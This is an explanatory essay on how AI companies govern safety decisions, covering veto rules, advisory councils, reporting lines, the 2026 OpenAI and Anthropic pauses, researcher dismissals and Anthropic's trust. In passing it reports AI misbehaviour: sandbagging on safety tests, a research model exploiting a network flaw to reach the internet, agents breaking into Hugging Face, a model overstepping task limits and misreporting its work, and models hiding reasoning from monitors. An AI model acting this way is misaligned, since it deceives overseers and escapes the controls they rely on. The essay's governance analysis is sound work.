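Suppose three reviewers judge each model independently, and each one catches 70% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If any one of them can veto a release, an unsafe model gets through only when all three miss it, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. Together, the reviewers therefore catch 97.3% of unsafe models. A safe model gets through only when all three clear it, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so they block 27.1% of safe models.

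Now suppose that blocking a model takes a majority of the three reviewers. The probability that exactly two or all three flag an unsafe model is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³, so they block 78.4% of unsafe models. The same formula for safe models gives 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or only 2.8%.

Which rule is better depends on how many models are unsafe and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If ten models in every hundred are unsafe, the individual veto stops about two more of them than majority voting does, but it also blocks about 22 more safe models. The veto is worth having if releasing an unsafe model does at least twelve times as much harm as blocking a safe one. That condition is easily met for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but probably not for one that sometimes gives poor tax advice.

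The calculation assumes the reviewers make mistakes independently. In practice they read the same reports, rely on the same tests and often share the same training. The table compares three reviewers who are fully independent, three who always agree, and three who judge independently in half of all cases and reach the same verdict, as if they were one person, in the other half.

| Rule for blocking a release | Independent: unsafe caught / safe blocked | Same verdict in half of cases | Always the same verdict |
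|---|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer | 97.3% / 27.1% | 84% / 19% | 70% / 10% |
| Two of three | 78.4% / 2.8% | 74% / 6% | 70% / 10% |
| All three | 34.3% / 0.1% | 52% / 5% | 70% / 10% |

Under the individual veto, the share of unsafe models that are approved rises from under 3% to about 16% when the reviewers share half their verdicts. If they always agree, every voting rule gives the same result as a single reviewer.

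If a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use, everyone who relies on the results can be misled, however many of them hold a veto. OpenAI studies this risk, known as "sandbagging". When OpenAI finds the behaviour, it plans to use tests that overcome it or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability. The Safety Advisory Group can also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence. A reviewer with different evidence may improve the decision more than several extra votes based on the same report.

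The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed the same trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In what they call a hierarchy, a project has to pass one decision-maker after another. In a polyarchy, any decision-maker can approve a project alone, so another may still approve a project that the first rejects. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones. Which arrangement works better depends on the mix of projects and how damaging each kind of mistake is.

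An individual veto makes a safety council a hierarchy in this sense. A company in which a product team can take a rejected model to another executive is a polyarchy (the bottom row of the table). The AI industry as a whole is also closer to a polyarchy, since each developer can release its own model whatever the others decide. Anthropic and OpenAI both account for this problem by making exceptions for risks that other developers already pose.

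### Is advice without a veto worthless?

Critics of advisory bodies can argue that a council's opinion matters only when it differs from the chief executive's. On this view, the chief executive in those cases has a reason to launch, such as a customer's deadline, and faces no penalty for ignoring the advice. Members notice this and stop objecting, so outsiders learn little even from their approval. Axon's ethics board fits this description, since its vote against armed drones did not bind the chief executive.

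Ignoring advice can have consequences, even when the adviser has no power to decide. Drug companies, for example, regularly take advice that ruins their plans. In a large clinical trial, patients and doctors usually do not know who is getting the new drug. A data monitoring committee, a small group of clinicians and statisticians from outside the company, sees each group's results while the trial is running. It can recommend that the company funding the trial stop, change or continue it, but the company decides.

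In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a drug that raises "good" cholesterol, in about 15,000 patients. Half took it with an established cholesterol drug, and the others took the established drug alone. Pfizer had reportedly spent some $800 million on torcetrapib, and its chief executive had praised it to investors at the end of November. On 2 December the monitoring committee told Pfizer that 82 patients on the combination had died, against 51 in the other group, and recommended stopping the trial. If the drug had no effect on survival, a gap that wide would occur by chance in fewer than one trial in a hundred. Pfizer ended the trial that day and abandoned the drug. The final count was 93 deaths against 59 (Barter et al., *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2007).

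The committee had no veto, but Pfizer would have found its advice very hard to ignore. Doctors could have refused to keep giving patients the drug. The ethics committees that approve trials at hospitals could have withdrawn approval, and the US Food and Drug Administration could have ordered a halt. Patients' families could have sued and used the recommendation as evidence. The committee could also compare deaths among patients taking the drug with deaths in a comparison group.

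Advice can carry weight without a veto, since companies usually follow their monitoring committees. But much of that weight comes from other people's power to act on the advice. An AI safety council has less of this support, because its evidence is often a disputed test score and people outside the company may never learn what it recommended. OpenAI partly addresses this by documenting its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning and letting employees request a summary of the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Staff who know that their chief executive has rejected safety advice can object, resign or alert the board.

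Advisers can raise doubts earlier than members with a veto, who may hesitate to stop a launch single-handedly without proof. Advice is enough for decisions the company can easily reverse, as long as someone with power learns when managers reject it. Requiring the council's consent is safer for steps the company cannot reverse, such as publishing a model for anyone to download.

### The Deployment Safety Board

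People can skip a formal approval step. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's prior approval.

Kevin Roose reported the test in *The New York Times* in June 2024, based on an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft at first denied that the tests in India had used the model, but later confirmed that Bing had run small trials with an early version and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand.

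Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that Altman told OpenAI's directors the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4, but that when Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the records, she found approval for only one. Nobody had told the directors about the test in India either, and one heard of it from an employee in a hallway. These accounts are journalists' reconstructions of private conversations, but Microsoft confirmed the central fact about the test.

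The Deployment Safety Board formally had more power than a data monitoring committee, but Microsoft went ahead without the board's required approval, while Pfizer followed committee advice it could have rejected. These cases show that when a council's consent is required, someone needs to check that it was given, ideally before the model reaches any user, though two cases cannot show how often companies ignore a required approval or follow optional advice. A company could use software to block engineers from releasing a model until the council has recorded its approval. The rule also has to cover partners, because Microsoft had its own access to the model and could start a test without OpenAI's engineers.

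### Who decided the pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, but there is little public information about who has the power to stop a model.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks, according to Business Standard. It also held up its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company strengthened its safeguards in the meantime. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

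A second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model in training used a flaw in the network's settings to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to a summary of the company's November account by the Chinese technology site ITHome.

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It did not stay within the limits of its task reliably enough, and it fell short in how it reported its work to users. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that is too cautious may give up when a task becomes difficult. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* reports that the decision followed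 concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers.

Neither report names the person who made the decision, or mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. OpenAI's written procedure gave Altman or his delegate the final decision on a release. Most likely, researchers objected, the safety team agreed, and Altman or his delegate accepted their view. This is an inference from the procedure, and the advisory group or the board committee may have been involved privately.

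Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its policy gives decisions on development to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so they probably made this one, though that is an inference. They did not need a formal trigger, because Anthropic has stated explicitly since version 3.1 of the policy that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit.

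Both chief executives may have wanted to stop as much as their safety staff did. Beaumont reports that Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown at the time, and Amodei had also called for one.

The September pause also left unclear how the decision to restart would be made. OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but the promise doesn't specify who "we" are or what evidence would make them confident. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The eventual goal is a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those in aviation and nuclear power. Requiring this would reverse the usual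 default, under which a run continues unless there is a reason to stop it. OpenAI treats it as an aspiration and is still writing the detailed rules.

OpenAI has made more progress on the technical means of stopping models. ITHome describes a "Control Room" system that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each need their own off switch. A fast switch makes the power to stop a model effective, provided the people who notice a danger are allowed to use it.

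### Sharma's three tests

Sharma suggests that boards test whether a company could stop a model under commercial pressure by asking whether someone has the authority to pause it, whether the company has enough money to sustain the pause, and whether people who bypass the rules face consequences.

Sharma wants a company to specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work restarts, and who can override it. The chief executive should not be able to "proceed first and explain later". OpenAI and Anthropic have both named the people who make final decisions, which some of their competitors have not done. Their published rules are weaker on what triggers a pause and what must change before work restarts.

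The money test is whether the company could afford to use its authority. Sharma argues that a board which budgets for acceleration but leaves no capacity for restraint "has already tilted the decision". OpenAI's 11-day pause, about an eighth as long as the 90-day delay in his stress test, shows that the company could bear a short interruption to training. A three-month delay to a product customers have already paid for would be much harder to bear, especially for Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November 2026 and whose investors will now see its results every quarter.

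If management bypasses a safeguard, Sharma recommends that the matter go promptly to the responsible board committee, with a plan to correct the problem and clear consequences for an unauthorised override. He also recommends that business customers negotiate for notice when promised protections materially change and, where feasible, for a right to leave the contract. Customers could then penalise the company financially, which the safety council cannot do.

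OpenAI promises to investigate reported breaches of its framework and to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action", but it does not list penalties. A company can penalise someone for bypassing its safety council only if its rules forbid doing so. OpenAI's leaders are allowed to decide without its council, the Safety Advisory Group, so a chief executive who released a model before the group had finished its review might not have broken the decision rules.

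## Reporting lines and access to information

A safety council with a veto can use it only if its members hear about a danger in time. What they hear depends on reporting lines and rights to information, which are easy to confuse. A reporting line links an employee to the manager they answer to, who sets their tasks, appraises their work, influences their pay and can usually start a dismissal. A right to information lets someone read documents, attend meetings or question staff, but gives them no say over anyone's career.

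A board safety committee may have the right to see every test result, but the testers' promotions may depend on an executive who wants to launch the model. Testers in that position may play down bad results or avoid the test most likely to cause trouble.

A right to information also helps only people who know what to ask for. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, but a director who has never heard of a worrying test is unlikely to ask for the report on it. Employees normally tell their managers what has gone wrong, so news can move up a reporting line without anyone requesting it.

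### Who the head of safety answers to

Suppose a tester finds, three weeks before a launch, that the new model can switch off its own monitoring, and tells the head of safety. What happens next depends largely on who the head of safety reports to.

A head of safety who reports to the head of research works close to the people who build the model and can often get a fault fixed before anyone writes a formal report. But the head of research has promised the model by a certain date and can decide whether to pass a safety finding on to the chief executive. He or she may sincerely see the finding as a bug that the team will fix next week, so the chief executive hears about it late or is told that it has already been solved.

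A head of safety who reports to the chief executive can raise safety concerns without going through the research department, and can argue with its head as an equal. The chief executive can also delay a launch immediately. However, the directors may learn only what the chief executive tells them, and a chief executive who has promised customers a launch may be reluctant to report problems.

A separate line to the board lets the head of safety raise concerns with the directors even if the chief executive objects. Companies often draw this as a dotted line on their organization charts because the directors hear from the head of safety but do not direct the daily work. However, a chief executive who expects the head of safety to report every disagreement may stop sharing plans with them. Part-time directors may also struggle to tell a serious warning from an ordinary disagreement among engineers.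 If the chief executive alone can dismiss the head of safety, the head of safety needs courage to use the line.

The table shows how much difference the reporting layers could make if each person who can hold back a warning forwards four out of every five they receive.

| The head of safety answers to | Who can hold back a warning before it reaches the board | Share that arrives |
|---|---|---|
| The head of research | Head of safety, head of research, chief executive | 0.8³, or 51% |
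| The chief executive | Head of safety, chief executive | 0.8², or 64% |
| The chief executive, with a separate line to the board | Head of safety | 80% |

If testers could also write to the board directly, and did so for half of the warnings that the head of safety held back, the board would receive 90% of warnings. These numbers are invented and assume that each person decides independently. If everyone holds back the same unwelcome warnings, removing a layer helps much less. Some filtering is also useful, since many warnings are mistaken and directors cannot study them all.

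### The Columbia inquiry

In NASA's space shuttle programme, safety staff depended on the people they were supposed to check. During the launch of the shuttle *Columbia* on 16 January 2003, a piece of foam insulation broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. The damaged shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its report that August.

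While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers assessing the damage wanted the military to photograph the wing. The inquiry counted three separate requests for images, and none succeeded. The engineers sent one through their own department instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers took it for a technical wish rather than an operational need. The head of the mission management team looked for a formal requirement behind the requests, found none and called off the effort.

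Safety officials attended the relevant meetings, but the inquiry described them as "present but passive". It found that this was partly because the safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for its resources and could not carry out detailed analyses of its own. Its staff could either accept the programme's analysis or argue in a meeting against people who almost always knew more. One safety manager at the Johnson Space Center in Houston represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters at the same time, which the inquiry saw as a conflict of interest.

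NASA had received similar advice after the shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, when a presidential commission called for a safety office at headquarters with direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but the 2003 inquiry found that it still lacked direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff. Those staff formally reported to headquarters, but the programme still controlled their funding.

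The inquiry recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. This body would be responsible for the technical requirements, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The inquiry also recommended that the headquarters safety office have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety organisation.

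NASA set up an engineering and safety centre in 2003 whose specialists could examine problems in any programme. It then gave the new technical authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named experts. NASA soon reorganised the system around its field centres under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, with separate branches for engineering, safety and health. The experts' authority and funding still came from outside the programmes they checked.

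In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery*, because foam might again break off the tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, heard their objections, which were put on record, and decided to launch. He argued that the foam threatened the vehicle more than the crew, who could wait for rescue on the International Space Station. *Discovery* returned safely, but one safe flight does not prove that he judged the risk correctly.

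The bad news reached the person who could act on it, which had not happened with the space shuttle *Columbia*. A separate reporting line brings an objection to the top, but it does not decide the matter. The evidence is limited, because an accident inquiry starts from a disaster and cannot show how often dependent safety staff caught problems in time. But it does describe a mechanism that could work the same way at an AI company, where testers may also get their budgets, data and computing time from the people they check.

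### Escalation rules, private sessions and dissent

An escalation rule specifies what employees must report, to whom and by when, so that they do not have to decide whether a problem is worth bothering their managers about. Larkfield, the fictional company with the model charter, could require the engineer on duty to tell the head of safety within an hour if a model leaves its permitted environment. The head of safety would then have a day to tell the chair of the board safety committee. The chief executive would get a copy of the message but could not hold it back.

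Such rules work best for events that people can recognise. Disagreements about judgement need a different procedure, and NASA has one for what it calls dissenting opinions. An employee who thinks a decision is seriously wrong can ask for a formal review, so they don't have to go behind a manager's back. Both sides write down the facts they agree on, where they differ and why, and take the document to the next level of management. The dispute can go as far as NASA's administrator.

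OpenAI may have needed a dissent procedure before its agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to Altman on 29 October 2026. According to the letter, which cites *The New York Times*, two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this account is right, the warning reached senior people. A dissent procedure could have let someone without a launch date to meet consider their reply.

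OpenAI staff can send complaints about slow work directly to senior leaders through a "friction" email address, and Altman sometimes steps in, according to NDTV Profit's *Blocked At Work?*. Results have included a pilot scheme to give staff with long commutes priority for parking. But a former team leader who had received dozens of these messages said sending one was the most disruptive thing a colleague could do. A safety channel would be just as disruptive if nobody sorted the messages, and a tired recipient might start to ignore them. OpenAI refers employees who suspect breaches of its *Preparedness Framework* to a separate policy on raising concerns. The law also protects some whistleblowers, but people who rely on that protection have usually already fallen out with the company.

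Directors can avoid depending on complaints by meeting staff privately, without the chief executive. The New York Stock Exchange requires the audit committees of listed companies to meet separately and periodically with management, the internal auditors and the outside auditor. A board safety committee could do the same with the head of safety, the chair of the safety council and a few testers the directors choose. These meetings should follow a fixed schedule, because a special request for one can look like an accusation. Directors might ask which test result worried each person most, and whether anyone changed a report before the board saw it.

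Information is useful only to directors who can understand it and follow it up. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a critic of OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the company's Safety and Security Committee, particularly if it could hire its own staff. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. A director with his background can question a tester directly instead of relying on a manager's summary. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

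### What Helen Toner says the board was not told

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, when she and three other directors dismissed Altman. They said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". He returned within five days, and she left the board.

Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said that he gave them inaccurate information on several occasions about the company's few formal safety processes, so the board could hardly know how well these worked.

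Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, replied that the board was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. He pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale that found that concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development had not caused the old board's decision. In *The Economist*, Taylor and another director, Lawrence Summers, rejected her claims and described Altman as highly forthcoming with them. They added that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

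That last argument concerns whether the launch was important enough to mention to the directors beforehand, and does not contradict Toner's claim that nobody mentioned it. Outsiders have only her word against the company's on the safety processes, because OpenAI published only a summary of the WilmerHale review. Keach Hagey's reporting on the missing approvals for GPT-4 supports Toner's account, but it too covers private conversations.

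In October 2023, by Toner's account, two executives brought the directors their own evidence about Altman. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo, using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. If a chief scientist with a board seat felt he needed such precautions, a junior tester would probably not have felt safe contacting a director. Regular private sessions could have given the executives a routine way to speak earlier and the directors more time to check what they heard.

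### The dispute over the preparedness team

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its story when Constantin added the denial to her article.

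According to both accounts, senior staff in existing teams now lead the work on separate subjects, including cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI added that they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain, whom it had not previously named in that role. The accounts conflict on whether these leaders still form a preparedness team.

Constantin's article argued that no single team had a complete view any longer. A manager shared by the teams can combine what they know, provided the subject leaders tell her enough. Even if the biology and cybersecurity risks each look tolerable alone, someone still has to check whether one model combines them. The Safety Advisory Group could do that, but its members need to see the work on both subjects.

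The arrangement may also be older than the *Financial Times* report suggests. An OpenAI spokesperson had already said in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The company had also put "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", whose chair serves a one-year term. The rotation is meant to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. It may also make a chair cautious if the chair will report the following year to a manager whose plans the group reviews.

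OpenAI did not name Jain's manager in its statement. Another executive, Mia Glaese, is vice president of research and safety, so research and safety may share a manager at some level. If they do, OpenAI is close to the design in which the head of safety reports to the head of research, but a job title is weak evidence for that.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

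All three had been campaigning to keep models' reasoning visible. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and monitors can read these for signs of misbehaviour. In August, Balesni and others drafted a proposal for AI companies to agree not to build models that hide this reasoning. Balesni discussed it with a director and a senior executive, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation reprinted in *Hindustan Times*. A safety researcher at OpenAI could therefore reach the board informally.

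On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that revealed less of the model's thinking. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak, and its security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who was helping METR with the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers a week later, in simultaneous meetings.

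OpenAI maintains that the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company claimed that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described. It told the *Journal* that using Signal was against its rules but was not the only reason for the dismissals.

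The researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak wrote that he was told only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that "nothing was put in writing". In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. OpenAI's answers to Forlini's questions, in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), did not link the dismissals to contact with METR.

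Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported herself within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the access itself was not the problem.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because a company may have good reasons to dismiss a safety researcher that privacy may prevent it from explaining. Public criticism alone probably does not explain why the company chose these three, because 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition to slow frontier AI development. Korbak had also posted that he was very happy to be allowed to say he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. But the three were unusually prominent, and two of them worked closely with outsiders on subjects that embarrassed the company.

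An earlier case gives OpenAI a reason to say little. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher it dismissed in 2024, claims he lost his job for taking security concerns to the board. OpenAI denied that those concerns led to his dismissal. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi points out that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong, and that this made the company look worse.

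Not explaining the dismissals protects OpenAI and perhaps the people it dismissed, but colleagues then have to guess what conduct could get them dismissed too. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns. He has a stake in the matter, but the fear is plausible even if OpenAI's reasons were sound.

### Who answered the letter

On 8 October the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They told the three bodies they were writing because "you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

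The letter does not explain what the Mission Advisory Council is. In November, OpenAI described who may review and oversee its safety decisions but named only the other two bodies, so the council's members, powers and place in the company remain unclear. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had broken up a team with a similar name, but the names alone do not establish that the council and the team are connected.

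The researchers had addressed their letter, which complained about a management decision, to the three bodies that review or oversee management's work. Management replied publicly on 9 October through OpenAI's "research leaders", who agreed that the industry should preserve monitoring and said that contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. None of the three bodies signed the reply, though any of them may have answered privately.

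The Safety Advisory Group works for management, so it could hardly review a dismissal. The board committee is better placed to do so. Its members could read the investigation file in confidence, interview the three researchers, and check whether the dismissals had cut off information that directors need. They could then announce that they had done this without publishing personnel records. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal.

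The request for clear rules on outside contacts is easier to meet, because it does not depend on who was right. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so Korbak had to work with METR while the rules were changing. Anthropic has since told its employees that they should share information with METR's embedded staff, except in listed categories such as the design of its models. With a rule like that, researchers know before a conversation what they may say.

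## Independence: who appoints, pays and removes the overseers

How freely a director or safety council member can act depends largely on who appointed her, who pays her and who can remove her. Even if good reporting lines bring a tester's warning to a director in time, she may keep quiet because she owes her seat to the person she would have to oppose.

### Four kinds of independence

An overseer is independent of management if the chief executive and other managers cannot appoint, pay or dismiss her. A company's head of safety lacks this independence, while a professor on the board usually has it.

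An overseer is independent of the controlling shareholder if the person or group with most of the votes cannot appoint, pay or remove her. People easily confuse this with independence from management, because at many technology companies the founder is both chief executive and controlling shareholder. But a founder who retires from management and keeps most of the votes can still vote a director off the board.

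An overseer is financially independent if she gains nothing from a launch. A director who owns $20 million of the company's shares may lose money from a delay even if nobody puts pressure on her. An overseer also needs some independence from her colleagues' opinion, because she may have to object when everyone else wants to proceed and the staff would be furious.

Stock exchanges use a narrower definition. Under Nasdaq's listing rules, a director is not independent if the company has employed her in the past three years, or if she or a close relative received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period, excluding board fees and a few other payments. The company's board must also find that she has no relationship that would interfere with her judgement. Neither owning shares nor owing her seat to a controlling shareholder disqualifies her. The definition covers ties to management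 well and financial ties only partly, and it barely addresses control by a founder or social pressure.

### A committee that one founder can replace

In a hypothetical listed company, the founder and chief executive holds 60% of the votes. The board's safety committee consists of a retired judge, a virologist and a former bank supervisor. None of them has worked for the company, owns its shares or knew the founder before joining. They receive a fixed fee and meet every independence test in Nasdaq's rules.

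A founder with a majority of the votes can usually replace a committee whose members are all formally independent. If a three-member committee refuses to approve a new model, the founder can remove all three members the next day and elect three others who also pass every test of independence, and the new committee can then approve the model. Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, generally allows a majority shareholder to do this without giving a reason, and without a meeting unless the company's charter forbids it.

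The founder would seldom need to replace committee members. Members who know that he can replace them may drop objections they expect to lose, and he can choose people at the start who are unlikely to object. Outsiders might then take the absence of clashes between the committee and the founder as a sign of good management.

Larkfield's model charter has the same weakness. It protects safety council members from being removed for how they vote on a model, but the board safety committee applies that rule. A founder who can replace the directors on the committee can also choose who judges whether a council member is guilty of misconduct.

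Companies can make directors harder to remove by giving them fixed terms, allowing removal only for serious misconduct, or letting another body fill their seats. Anthropic lets another body fill some of its board seats.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control of its board between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it set up in 2023 and designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The seven founders vote through Founder LLC. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus for investors lists five classes of stock. The table draws on NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

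| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share; together 49.9% on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds a single share | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of some directors |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them |
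| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a single share | Elects and removes directors who make up a majority of the board |

Classes E, F and T carry no economic rights, so the trustees neither gain nor lose money from their share. Each of the seven founders has one vote within Founder LLC, and any four of them can decide how it votes. The founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, counting certain stock options, so their total share of the vote is higher than 50.1%.

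The trust elects three of the seven directors on its own. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders' majority decides those elections. The trust nominates the seventh, whose vote could break a tie, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove this director. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which retells an Associated Press report, adds that the founders will probably control that committee.

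Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose candidates for the board. It exempts "controlled companies", in which one person, group or company has more than half of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee. The trust's majority therefore legally allows a founder to sit on the committee that can refuse the trust's fourth director.

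Suppose the trustees learn that Dario Amodei plans to release a model they consider dangerous. They cannot block the release or dismiss him themselves, but they can replace their own three directors with people who would vote to stop him. That gives them three of the seven votes. To get a fourth, they have to persuade the seventh director or get the nominating committee to accept a new one, and customers may have the model by then. The trust is therefore better suited to changing Anthropic's direction over several years than to stopping a single release.

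### Who chooses the trustees

Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. This keeps investors out of the choice but gives the company a say in who oversees it. Anthropic's founders also helped select the first trustees. Frazier, the AI law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that this might help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the structure "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

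In October 2026 the trustees of Anthropic's trust were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* reports that one place was still vacant. The trust also advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

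None of the four made his career in AI safety research. In mid-2026, before Stubbs joined, Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, thought the trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but the danger of losing control of AI less well. The trust had more AI safety expertise early on, when its members included Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly concludes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than one for AI safety. Although a former central banker has some experience of unpopular decisions, trustees have to recognise a dangerous plan before they can choose directors who would oppose it. They can hire or consult experts, but the people best able to explain the danger mostly work for the company.

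### How Anthropic can change the trust

The trust's independence also depends on who can abolish it or reduce its powers. The trust's designers explained the original rules in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of directors, with the board. A supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the size required was to grow over time as the technology became more powerful.

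Outsiders struggled to work out what these rules meant because Anthropic did not publish all the details. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* suggested that stockholders might be able to strip the trust of its power fairly easily. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later reading of the company's charter, concluded that Anthropic could not take away the powers of the trust's shares while those shares existed.

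Under the 2026 structure, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely through their Class F share, and the trust to take over only after enough founders have left. According to KSL, once most founders have left and the Class F share no longer exists, Anthropic will elect its directors in three groups for three-year terms. An investor who bought a majority of the ordinary shares could not then replace all the shareholder-elected directors at once.

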